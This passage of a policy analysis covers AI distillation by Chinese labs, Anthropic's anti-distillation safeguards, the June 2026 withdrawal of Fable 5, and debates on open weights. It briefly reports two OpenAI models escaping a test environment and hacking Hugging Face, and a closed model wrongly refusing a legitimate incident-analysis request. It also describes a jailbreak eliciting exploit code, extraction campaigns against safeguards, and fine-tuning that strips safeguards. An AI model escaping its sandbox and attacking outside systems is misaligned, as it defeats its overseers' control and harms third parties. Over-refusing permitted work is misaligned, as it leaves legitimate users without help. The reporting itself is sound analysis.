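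Distillation is the only one of the three that clearly favours the lab that is behind. The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on R1's answers. The MATH benchmark contains competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
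| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student is about a twentieth of R1's size, a bigger gap than the table suggests, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token. The student still kept most of R1's performance. The smallest student scored 13 points below R1 on MATH and 51 below on AIME, and did little better than guessing on GPQA. So small students can learn common skills cheaply, but harder ones need a bigger model.

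The saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts results that vary this much between tests, so it looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

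From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can save several-fold but not tenfold. Take a saving of three. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute then works as if the gap were

10 / 3 ≈ 3.3.

That is a big improvement, although a rival with 3.3 times the effective compute is still well ahead. The calculation also assumes that distillation makes all of the lab's work cheaper. If it helps with only half of it, the overall saving is

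1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5,

and the gap stays at about 6.7. Frontier labs distil their own models too, so some of the saving goes to both sides.

### What Anthropic says it found

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running campaigns to extract Claude's abilities. The company counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that OpenAI and Google had reported similar activity around the same time as Anthropic.

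Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described attacks by seven Chinese labs since February and gave the number of exchanges for five of them. Those five counts total about 190 million, the source of the often-quoted "nearly 200 million."

| Lab | February report | September report | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
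| Alibaba | None given | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None given | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None given | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | None given | | |

The periods differ so much in length that the totals aren't a good way to rank the labs. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was over three times as high.

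Anthropic alleges that Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It says Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's answers and kept copies for training.

These are accusations from a competitor that also campaigns for limits on chip sales to China, and outsiders can't check the account data behind them. In February, Anthropic said that much of these labs' apparently rapid progress depended on American models, and that people had wrongly taken it as evidence that export controls don't work. That directly answers the argument that China will advance anyway, and it also suits Anthropic's interests. Still, Anthropic named specific labs with what it called high confidence, and two of its rivals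 had reported the same kind of activity.

### The denials and the Chinese documents

Moonshot rejected the suggestion that distillation explains Kimi K3, telling China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to a November Reuters report carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That statement leaves open whether Moonshot ever trained on Claude's answers. Alibaba and Z.ai didn't answer Reuters' questions. In talks with US officials in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property.

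Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and company and government documents. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* gives several examples:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1. They had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.
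- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.
- In February 2026, a team from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

The researchers in Shanghai must have got o1's answers after OpenAI blocked access from China, since o1 came out later. The documents are good evidence that distillation is ordinary practice in China and that people write about it openly. They are much weaker evidence about the flagship models, since these projects were small and mostly aimed at cheaper, specialised models.

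A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

### How much does it contribute?

Lambert, who trains open models himself, is the best-known sceptic. In February he estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He agreed that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he didn't think distillation was crucial, because it is hard to use a teacher model's answers to improve a student model. Researchers have often found that training on a strong teacher's answers makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

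Lambert's main argument is that in reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute, and a teacher can't do it for the student. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, from the summer, he added that distillation mattered more before labs scaled up reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead and the student needs some examples to start from. He also doubts that K3 gained anything from Claude Fable 5, which came out only about a month earlier.

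In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) questioned whether distillation is decisive. DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models, yet Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges from it, far fewer than from Moonshot or MiniMax. He wanted the US government's testing centre, CAISI, to study how much distillation adds before anyone wrote stricter rules.

It was a fair point in July, but the September report weakened it. DeepSeek's count for two weeks of July was 80 times its entire February figure. Lambert had also used the small February number to argue that DeepSeek's use of Claude would hardly affect its next model. His point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on any count, so it still stands.

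CNAS had already addressed the general doubt about whether distillation helps in June, arguing that these are skilled companies in a cut-throat market and would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't paying off. CNAS also cites a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread, and a Fudan University researcher who wants Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts. It also notes that China has few firms selling expert-written training data, so labs there may be getting from Claude what American labs buy from contractors.

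Companies would probably not have sent 151 million requests if distillation were useless to them. But an API is cheap compared with a data centre, so distillation could be well worth paying for even if it adds only a little to the finished model.

CNAS also overstates the quantities. It says the tokens from the February campaigns, even divided among the three labs, are orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised training. Splitting Lambert's range evenly gives 50 to 133 billion tokens per lab, or 8 to 21 times Epoch AI's estimate. The real split was very uneven, and by the same method DeepSeek's share was under 4 billion.

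Measuring distillation's effect properly would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the labs has the data. It also concedes that the pattern of Chinese models' strengths is inconclusive. They do relatively well at science and programming, which may be easy to distil, but companies short of chips would concentrate on those skills anyway.

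IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a March memo from another think tank, acknowledges the disagreement and recommends acting before it is resolved, because the potential harm is large. That may be reasonable policy, but it is not evidence of how large the effect is. In a May follow-up, IAPS stressed that a lab needs advanced chips to train on the answers it has collected through distillation, and that renting chips abroad frees its scarce chips at home for other work.

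### The defenses, and how much they cut

The American labs had been tightening their defenses for months. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing signs of distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic began showing users summaries of Claude's reasoning, trained classifiers to recognize extraction attempts and limited how reasoning could move between conversations and accounts.

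Anthropic announced the results on 12 October. Distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning than before, a cut of 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Blocking distillers also freed chips, and there's no sign that it slowed Anthropic's own research.

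It matters a lot whether the true figure is nearer 90% or 99%. If the cut applied equally to all 190 million exchanges in the September report, a 90% cut would leave 19 million, more than Anthropic had reported for all three labs in February, while a 99% cut would leave about 2 million. A lab that had been collecting hundreds of billions of tokens could lose most of that supply and still have enough for some purposes, because developers can distil R1 with around 4 billion, according to Epoch AI.

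Anthropic measured reasoning, the most valuable part, but Claude's final answers are still useful for training. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the figures come from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company says it doesn't know how long the protection will last. None of these percentages show whether a Chinese model got worse or arrived later as a result.

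### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Reuters reported in November that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. A source also said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, whose next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot's usual six-month interval would have put the release in January.

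If this is right, the strong form of "regardless" is wrong, at least for these two companies, since their work slowed after American labs made a useful input scarce. It would also count against Lambert's view that distillation isn't crucial. The two can be partly reconciled, because Lambert says distilled examples come at the start of a long post-training process. Those examples could add little to the final score and still delay the whole process if later steps depend on them.

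But the evidence is thin. Two unnamed people confirmed that Z.ai missed its date, but only one blamed the safeguards, and only "partly". The claim about Moonshot also comes from a single unnamed person. We don't know what these people saw or what their motives were. A company that is late has an incentive to blame foreign companies. But admitting that the safeguards hurt means admitting to distillation, which Moonshot plays down in public, so the sources weren't simply repeating the company's line. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and training runs at a new size often go wrong for ordinary technical reasons.

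A new US rule on chips makes the delays harder to interpret. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to supply Chinese firms with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside the United States. Chinese labs had used such centres to rent Nvidia chips without importing them. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 40% of their theoretical speed, that many chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so repeating Kimi K2's training run would take

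(3 × 10²⁴) / (3 × 10¹⁷) = 10⁷ seconds,

or almost four months. K3 is a much larger model. The threshold therefore bites on flagship models and leaves smaller projects alone.

The dates help to separate the two causes. Operators already providing such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. So the rule can explain little of the delay to a release that Z.ai had already missed in November, unless suppliers pulled back early. The later dates mostly reflect the rule. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the source thought the restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects 12 months or more between major releases only if it loses overseas computing entirely. It is unusually exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It is now looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach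 Chinese chipmakers.

From 2027 onwards, nobody outside these companies will be able to distinguish the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing distillation. Suppose a lab has a tenth of its rival's compute, but distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three, so the effective gap is 3.3-fold. If the lab loses half its compute and can no longer distill, the gap grows to 20-fold. Losing the chips doubles the gap and losing distillation triples it, but outsiders would see only that the lab's model was late.

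The report also gives a reason to expect the safeguards to become less effective. As Claude and GPT became harder to use, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models, whose latest releases had become good enough to be attractive. Google belongs to the same forum as OpenAI and Anthropic, so sharing warnings evidently didn't protect every member equally. Meta lets anyone download some of its models, and server safeguards can't stop a lab from collecting the outputs of a model it runs itself, though Reuters doesn't say which Meta models Moonshot used.

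Switching to a different teacher model may not reduce quality much. Lambert notes that developers of open reasoning datasets have struggled to make the strongest models work as teachers, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. Moonshot would still need time to rebuild and test its data. Judging by distillation alone, a delay of some months followed by recovery seems more likely than a permanent slowdown.

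In the longer run, the defenses could even help Chinese labs. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that labs dependent on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. The researchers in Shanghai gave a similar warning about their own field. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the labs have enough compute to learn those techniques on their own.

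Both companies have kept improving their models. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro at the start of November. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 late that month, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The Reuters report doesn't undermine the weak form of the claim, that Chinese labs will keep getting better.

### What the defenses cost ordinary experimenters

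Some of the burden falls on people who have nothing to do with Moonshot. The clearest case is an API change described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. When a developer continues a conversation, their software sends back the earlier messages along with Claude's encrypted reasoning. The API now returns an error if anything before that reasoning has changed. The rule applies to all API accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August using four other models.

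This affects agent builders in particular. Resending the whole record at every step is expensive, so many developers shorten it or swap tools partway through. They can still do so if they let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that Claude can use significantly more tokens without that reasoning. Anthropic's own tool for shortening the record is fine for someone who just wants a working agent, but someone trying to invent a better way of managing an agent's memory now has to work around the restriction or test the idea at a disadvantage.

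Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its safeguards block, to make repeated extraction attempts expensive. It puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. For an agent that makes 100 requests per task, a rate of exactly 0.1% would give a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

chance of at least one wrongly blocked request per task, if the errors were independent. They probably aren't. Most users would never see one, while somebody whose work resembles distillation, such as a student comparing how models reason, could see many.

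Researchers who study reasoning have lost the most. Lambert recalls that prominent early work on reasoning models used the reasoning that Gemini displayed before Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation. These researchers can still study open models, whose entire output is visible, but those models trail the frontier.

It is less clear whether small developers may train on closed models' answers. The usual contract ban on building competing models may cover their work, but Lambert wrote in February that no lab had taken action against a small model builder. The practice is common in America too. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and the Allen Institute's Olmo models draw on both open and closed teachers. Lambert worries that talk of "distillation attacks" will make all of this look illegitimate and harm academics and small companies more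 than Chinese labs. Sokhansanj shares the concern and wants measures aimed at fraudulent access. CNAS and IAPS both accept that distillation has legitimate uses, and CNAS limits its definition to unauthorised extraction at scale for foreign adversaries. A classifier may not be able to make the same distinction, since a student's requests and a lab's can look alike.

Experimenters also lose out when the defenses work as intended, because many of them build on Chinese open-weight models or use them as teachers, as Nvidia did for its Nemotron models. If the defenses delay K4 by six months, American hobbyists also get it six months later.

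## Limits on model sharing in the United States and China in 2026

Anthropic's measures against distillation made Claude more awkward for some customers to use, but did not cut them off. For 19 days in June 2026, however, the company's ordinary customers could not use its best model at all. This was the closest test so far of what happens when a frontier lab's API closes. The same summer, the US government held back an OpenAI release, and officials in Washington proposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

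### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Export controls usually apply to things a company sends abroad, but the department required an export licence for giving any foreign person access to the models, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*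 (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. By 9:59 pm, requests to them returned an error message pointing to the older Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official told Politico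 that the order was a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with new limits. Until 7 July, most subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to buy credits. A new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls and gave no criteria for doing so.

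### What users switched to

During the suspension of Fable 5, most of its users went back to Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.8. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on public GitHub projects during its first three days. In those three days, 82.3% of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had scored lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test (69.2% versus 80%).

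Hua measured developers' merge rate, which is how often their changes became part of a project within seven days, and compared the Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The comparison removes whatever affected both groups. For example, if the Fable 5 users' merge rate fell by three points when they lost the model and the other group's fell by one point over the same days, the method would attribute only two points to the loss.

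Averaged over losing Fable 5 and getting it back, access raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. Part of the reason the figure is small is that developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything. They named it in 82.3% of pull requests before the suspension and 26.9% after it, an average of 54.6%. Dividing the effect by the difference in use gives the gain per pull request that used Fable 5:

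1.4 / (0.546 − 0.009) ≈ 2.6 points.

Hua's own estimate is 2.7, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The developers also opened about as many pull requests a day while Fable 5 was suspended (5.0) as they did before its release (4.8) and after access returned (5.2).

This is good evidence that briefly losing Fable 5 did little harm to everyday programming, but much weaker evidence about research. The group's merge rate was already 92.7% before the release, so a better model could not raise it much. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. Hua suspects that people give agents jobs the older model could already do. An experimenter trying something that only just works with the best model could lose a great deal without changing these averages.

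Some users switched to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu launched the day after the cut-off. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that developers and businesses around the world were reassessing their dependence on American technology. GLM-5.2 was a fairly close substitute, scoring 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

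A personal blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), tracked the text that developers sent to models through OpenRouter. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% at the end of June, while Zhipu's rose from nothing to 6.7%. The post concludes that Zhipu ate Anthropic's share, but GLM-5.2 was new, cheap and good, and would have gained users anyway. Anthropic's traffic at the end of June, 5.63 trillion tokens, was also higher than before Fable 5 came out. In the first week of June it had 19.1% of about 24 trillion, or

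0.191 × 24 ≈ 4.6 trillion.

Anthropic's traffic peaked at 5.95 trillion in the week of Fable 5's release and had fallen about 5% by the end of the month, but it was still above its level before the release.

### Why 19 days can't show an effect on the frontier

Outside ideas take much longer than three weeks to reach a large model. Muon went from a blog post to Kimi K2 in about nine months, and OpenAI cited the YaRN paper two years after it came out. If somebody missed a discovery in June 2026 because Fable 5 was unavailable, the first model affected would probably come out in 2027. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July, but it must have done most of the work on both before the order.

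The possible effect is also tiny. Take the generous estimate that independent experimenters supplied 5% of the techniques in two leading models, and treat it as their share of frontier progress. If every one of them had stopped work completely for the whole suspension, the loss would have been

0.05 × 19 ≈ 1 day

of progress. Nobody could detect that. They didn't stop work, either, because GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the open models were all still available. People trying to improve language models had even less to lose, since Fable 5 already gave weaker help with building frontier models.

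A longer withdrawal might well slow the frontier, but it would do so by disrupting the labs' own research and reducing their income. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and labs now rely on their own models for research. Anthropic did not estimate the effect on its research in either of its statements. Labs also need paying customers to help fund their compute, and Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Labs could continue training for a while without releases, but the lost income would eventually mean they could afford fewer chips.

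### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to cooperate. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies would develop a classified test of cybersecurity abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They would also design a voluntary framework under which a developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before showing it to trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

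The public could wait longer than 30 days because a wider release usually follows the period when only the partners have the model, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news, and RANE (2026) quotes the company as saying it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The think tank argues that a request is hardly voluntary two weeks after the government has shut down a competitor's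 product. It regularly criticizes the administration, but OpenAI's own statements support the claim that the company would have preferred a broad launch.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so outsiders could not see which models it covers.

RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned that such limits threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. That worry is reasonable for sales. But a staged release is one of the mildest restrictions for frontier progress, because the lab's own researchers can keep using the model while outsiders wait, as they did for 12 days with GPT-5.6.

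Staged releases can also distort the measured lag of Chinese models. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one 120 days after the American model's public release. If a review had delayed that release by 30 days, the measured lag would have been 90 days, even though the Chinese lab had worked no faster.

### Kimi K3 and the proposals in Washington

Restricting American models was only half of the summer's argument. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and US officials accused it of having illegally trained the model on Fable 5's outputs. Moonshot denied this. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the responses that officials floated:

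- declaring a national emergency and restricting commercial transactions involving Chinese models
- using export controls to limit what American companies may take from abroad, which the article calls puzzling
- banning Chinese models from government systems
- having intelligence agencies and financial regulators send warning letters
- requiring disclosure, or putting informal pressure on companies through hostile congressional hearings.

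Lawfare also mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table".

Of these measures, a ban on government use would barely affect hobbyists, but liability for hosts would affect anyone who rents K3 from an American cloud company. That includes most experimenters, because the model is far too big for a home computer. None of the measures would delete copies people had already downloaded, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, while the debate was still going on.

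Washington's campaign against distillation had begun in April, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. His memo didn't ban anything, but he promised to share warnings with American companies and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract key features of closed American models, with sanctions among the possible penalties. The full House and the Senate still had to pass the bill before it could become law.

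The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter on Microsoft's site. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the letter defends distillation as a long-established research technique. The text on Microsoft's site also accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern and asks for narrow legal and commercial remedies.

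Many of the signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Microsoft rents out servers. The letter could still be right, but it is weak evidence of how much volunteers contribute.

Anthropic didn't sign, but three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he did not support a ban on open weights, saying it would not address his most serious security concerns. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he instead wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic argued that distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the frontier but not past it.

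Just Security sees Amodei's call for chip controls and distillation defenses as an indirect way to remove Anthropic's main open competitors. That may be unfair to his motives, but the measures would also affect experimenters. If they work, Chinese labs will have less to release openly, which will affect people who build on their weights even without a ban.

### Do open weights slow the frontier?

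Contrary to the usual argument, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage companies from investing in the next frontier model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a rebuttal on Truth on the Market that the International Center for Law & Economics also published, argues that free models are no great threat if customers still pay for the best ones, and that if customers leave, the best models weren't worth the extra money.

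The rebuttal is stronger as an economic argument than as an answer to whether frontier progress would slow. Customers could rationally choose a cheap model that meets their needs, and progress could still slow because nobody was paying for the expensive one. But there is little sign of this so far. Closed providers still took nearly all the revenue on OpenRouter in mid-2025, and investment in frontier labs has been enormous. Ball's argument is a warning about what could happen if open models caught up completely.

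### The security case, and the case against limits

The case for limiting open weights is that a mistaken release can't be undone. Commerce and Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening and return it with a better classifier, but nobody can do that with K3, whose weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get past a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning can't remove the separate classifiers that guard a hosted model, because they run on the company's servers.

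K3 was much worse than the leading American models at turning Chrome flaws into attacks. But the best open models match the best closed ones on cybersecurity after six to seven months. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model as capable at cybersecurity as June's public closed models around the turn of the year. The case for limits therefore depends less on K3 than on what its successors will be able to do, and on whether defenders can fix their software before open models catch up.

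A July incident shows why many cyber defenders oppose limits on model sharing. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then successfully used GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Such refusals are a drawback of relying on closed models, although access to a version with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5, might have solved the problem. GLM-5.2 could also help attackers, because it doesn't refuse such requests.

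Nathan Lambert and the investor Kevin Xu had argued more broadly in June, in Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, that open models give students and start-ups an alternative to expensive closed ones. They also repeated the old programmers' saying that with enough people looking, all bugs are easy to find. That is true of the software that runs a model but less convincing for the weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers and spot a dangerous ability the way a programmer spots an error. Their examples of open source's achievements, such as Linux and Android, show that it spreads technology and lowers prices, but not that outsiders make GPT or Claude better.

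A rule that stopped only American developers from publishing weights would be hard to justify on security grounds. A separate Just Security article argues that such a rule probably couldn't slow China and would push universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. That seems right as long as Chinese developers keep publishing weights. The rule might also face a constitutional challenge, since it is unclear whether model weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

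Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but says that open models should still be subject to a duty to reduce risks. The first Just Security article proposes letting any model, Chinese or American, into the US market once it has passed tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. China already screens models before their public release there, though for political content. A testing rule could bind cloud companies and businesses, but it would do little about a copy on a private server. It would also need a high threshold so that a volunteer who fine-tunes a small model would not face the same paperwork as Moonshot.

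### Beijing considers its own limits

People who expect open development to continue without the United States usually assume that China will keep sharing its models. On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss barring foreigners from their frontier models, according to Forkast. Ten days later, at a Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping called on countries to seize a historic chance to encourage open source, The Wire China reported.

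On 16 October, Beijing published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes several large exceptions. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

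The June order treated foreigners' use of a model on an American server as an export and stopped it. The Chinese draft doesn't restrict that kind of remote use, but it does cover deploying a restricted model overseas. The Chinese version could matter more to independent experimenters in the long run, because they need weights to work on a model's internals. K3 and K3.1 Pro are already public, but a future Kimi K4 might need a licence, and "simplified" could mean anything from filling in a form to being quietly refused.

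It also gives Beijing a way to stop the releases without announcing a ban. Chinese labs publish weights partly because doing so wins foreign users, and the government has allowed it. If Chinese models reached the frontier, the labs and the government might both reconsider, as Meta did about its own best models.

### Who each restriction affects

The table gives the likely effect of each kind of restriction. The entries on weights are forecasts based on how people use open models, because neither restriction on weights has been tried in a way that would allow a measurement like Hua's of the June withdrawal.

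| Restriction | Who loses access | Frontier labs | Follower labs | Independent experimenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional API block | Users in certain countries, or companies owned from there | Lose some sales, with no visible slowdown | Slowed slightly at most while other routes stay open | Must switch models if they live there |
| Anti-distillation measures | Accounts whose requests look like extraction | Lose some revenue but free some chips | Possibly delayed by months, on thin evidence | Face false alarms and hidden reasoning, and may get open models later |
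| Staged release | Everyone except chosen partners, for weeks | Keep using the model internally, but earn from it later | Wait longer to copy or distil it | Start weeks late |
| Full withdrawal | All or nearly all customers | Lose income, and some staff may lose the model too | Lose a teacher model but may gain customers | Lose little in 19 days, but more if it lasts |
| Ban on foreign weights | Companies and people in the country that imposes it | Face less cheap competition | Lose users there but can keep training | Lose the best models they can modify |
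| Limits on releasing weights | Anyone who would have downloaded later models | Closed models barely affected | Slowed if they build on others' weights | Lose future models, unless other countries keep publishing |

The two restrictions on weights do the most damage to independent experimenters and have little direct effect on the most capable models. A ban on foreign weights does little even to the labs it targets. Moonshot would lose American users but keep its researchers and whatever chips it could get. Anti-distillation measures come closest to slowing follower labs without cutting off everybody else, which is presumably why both Amodei and the industry letter could accept action against unlawful extraction.

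### Vetted access and delayed weights

Vetted access lets a lab restrict a model while approved people keep using it. Labs already do this, releasing Mythos 5 to selected US organisations and GPT-5.6 first to trusted partners. Lambert has suggested similar access for academics and nonprofit researchers, without the usual safeguards. Vetted access suits a university team like the one behind SWE-agent, because its employer can vouch for it and it can describe its project in advance.

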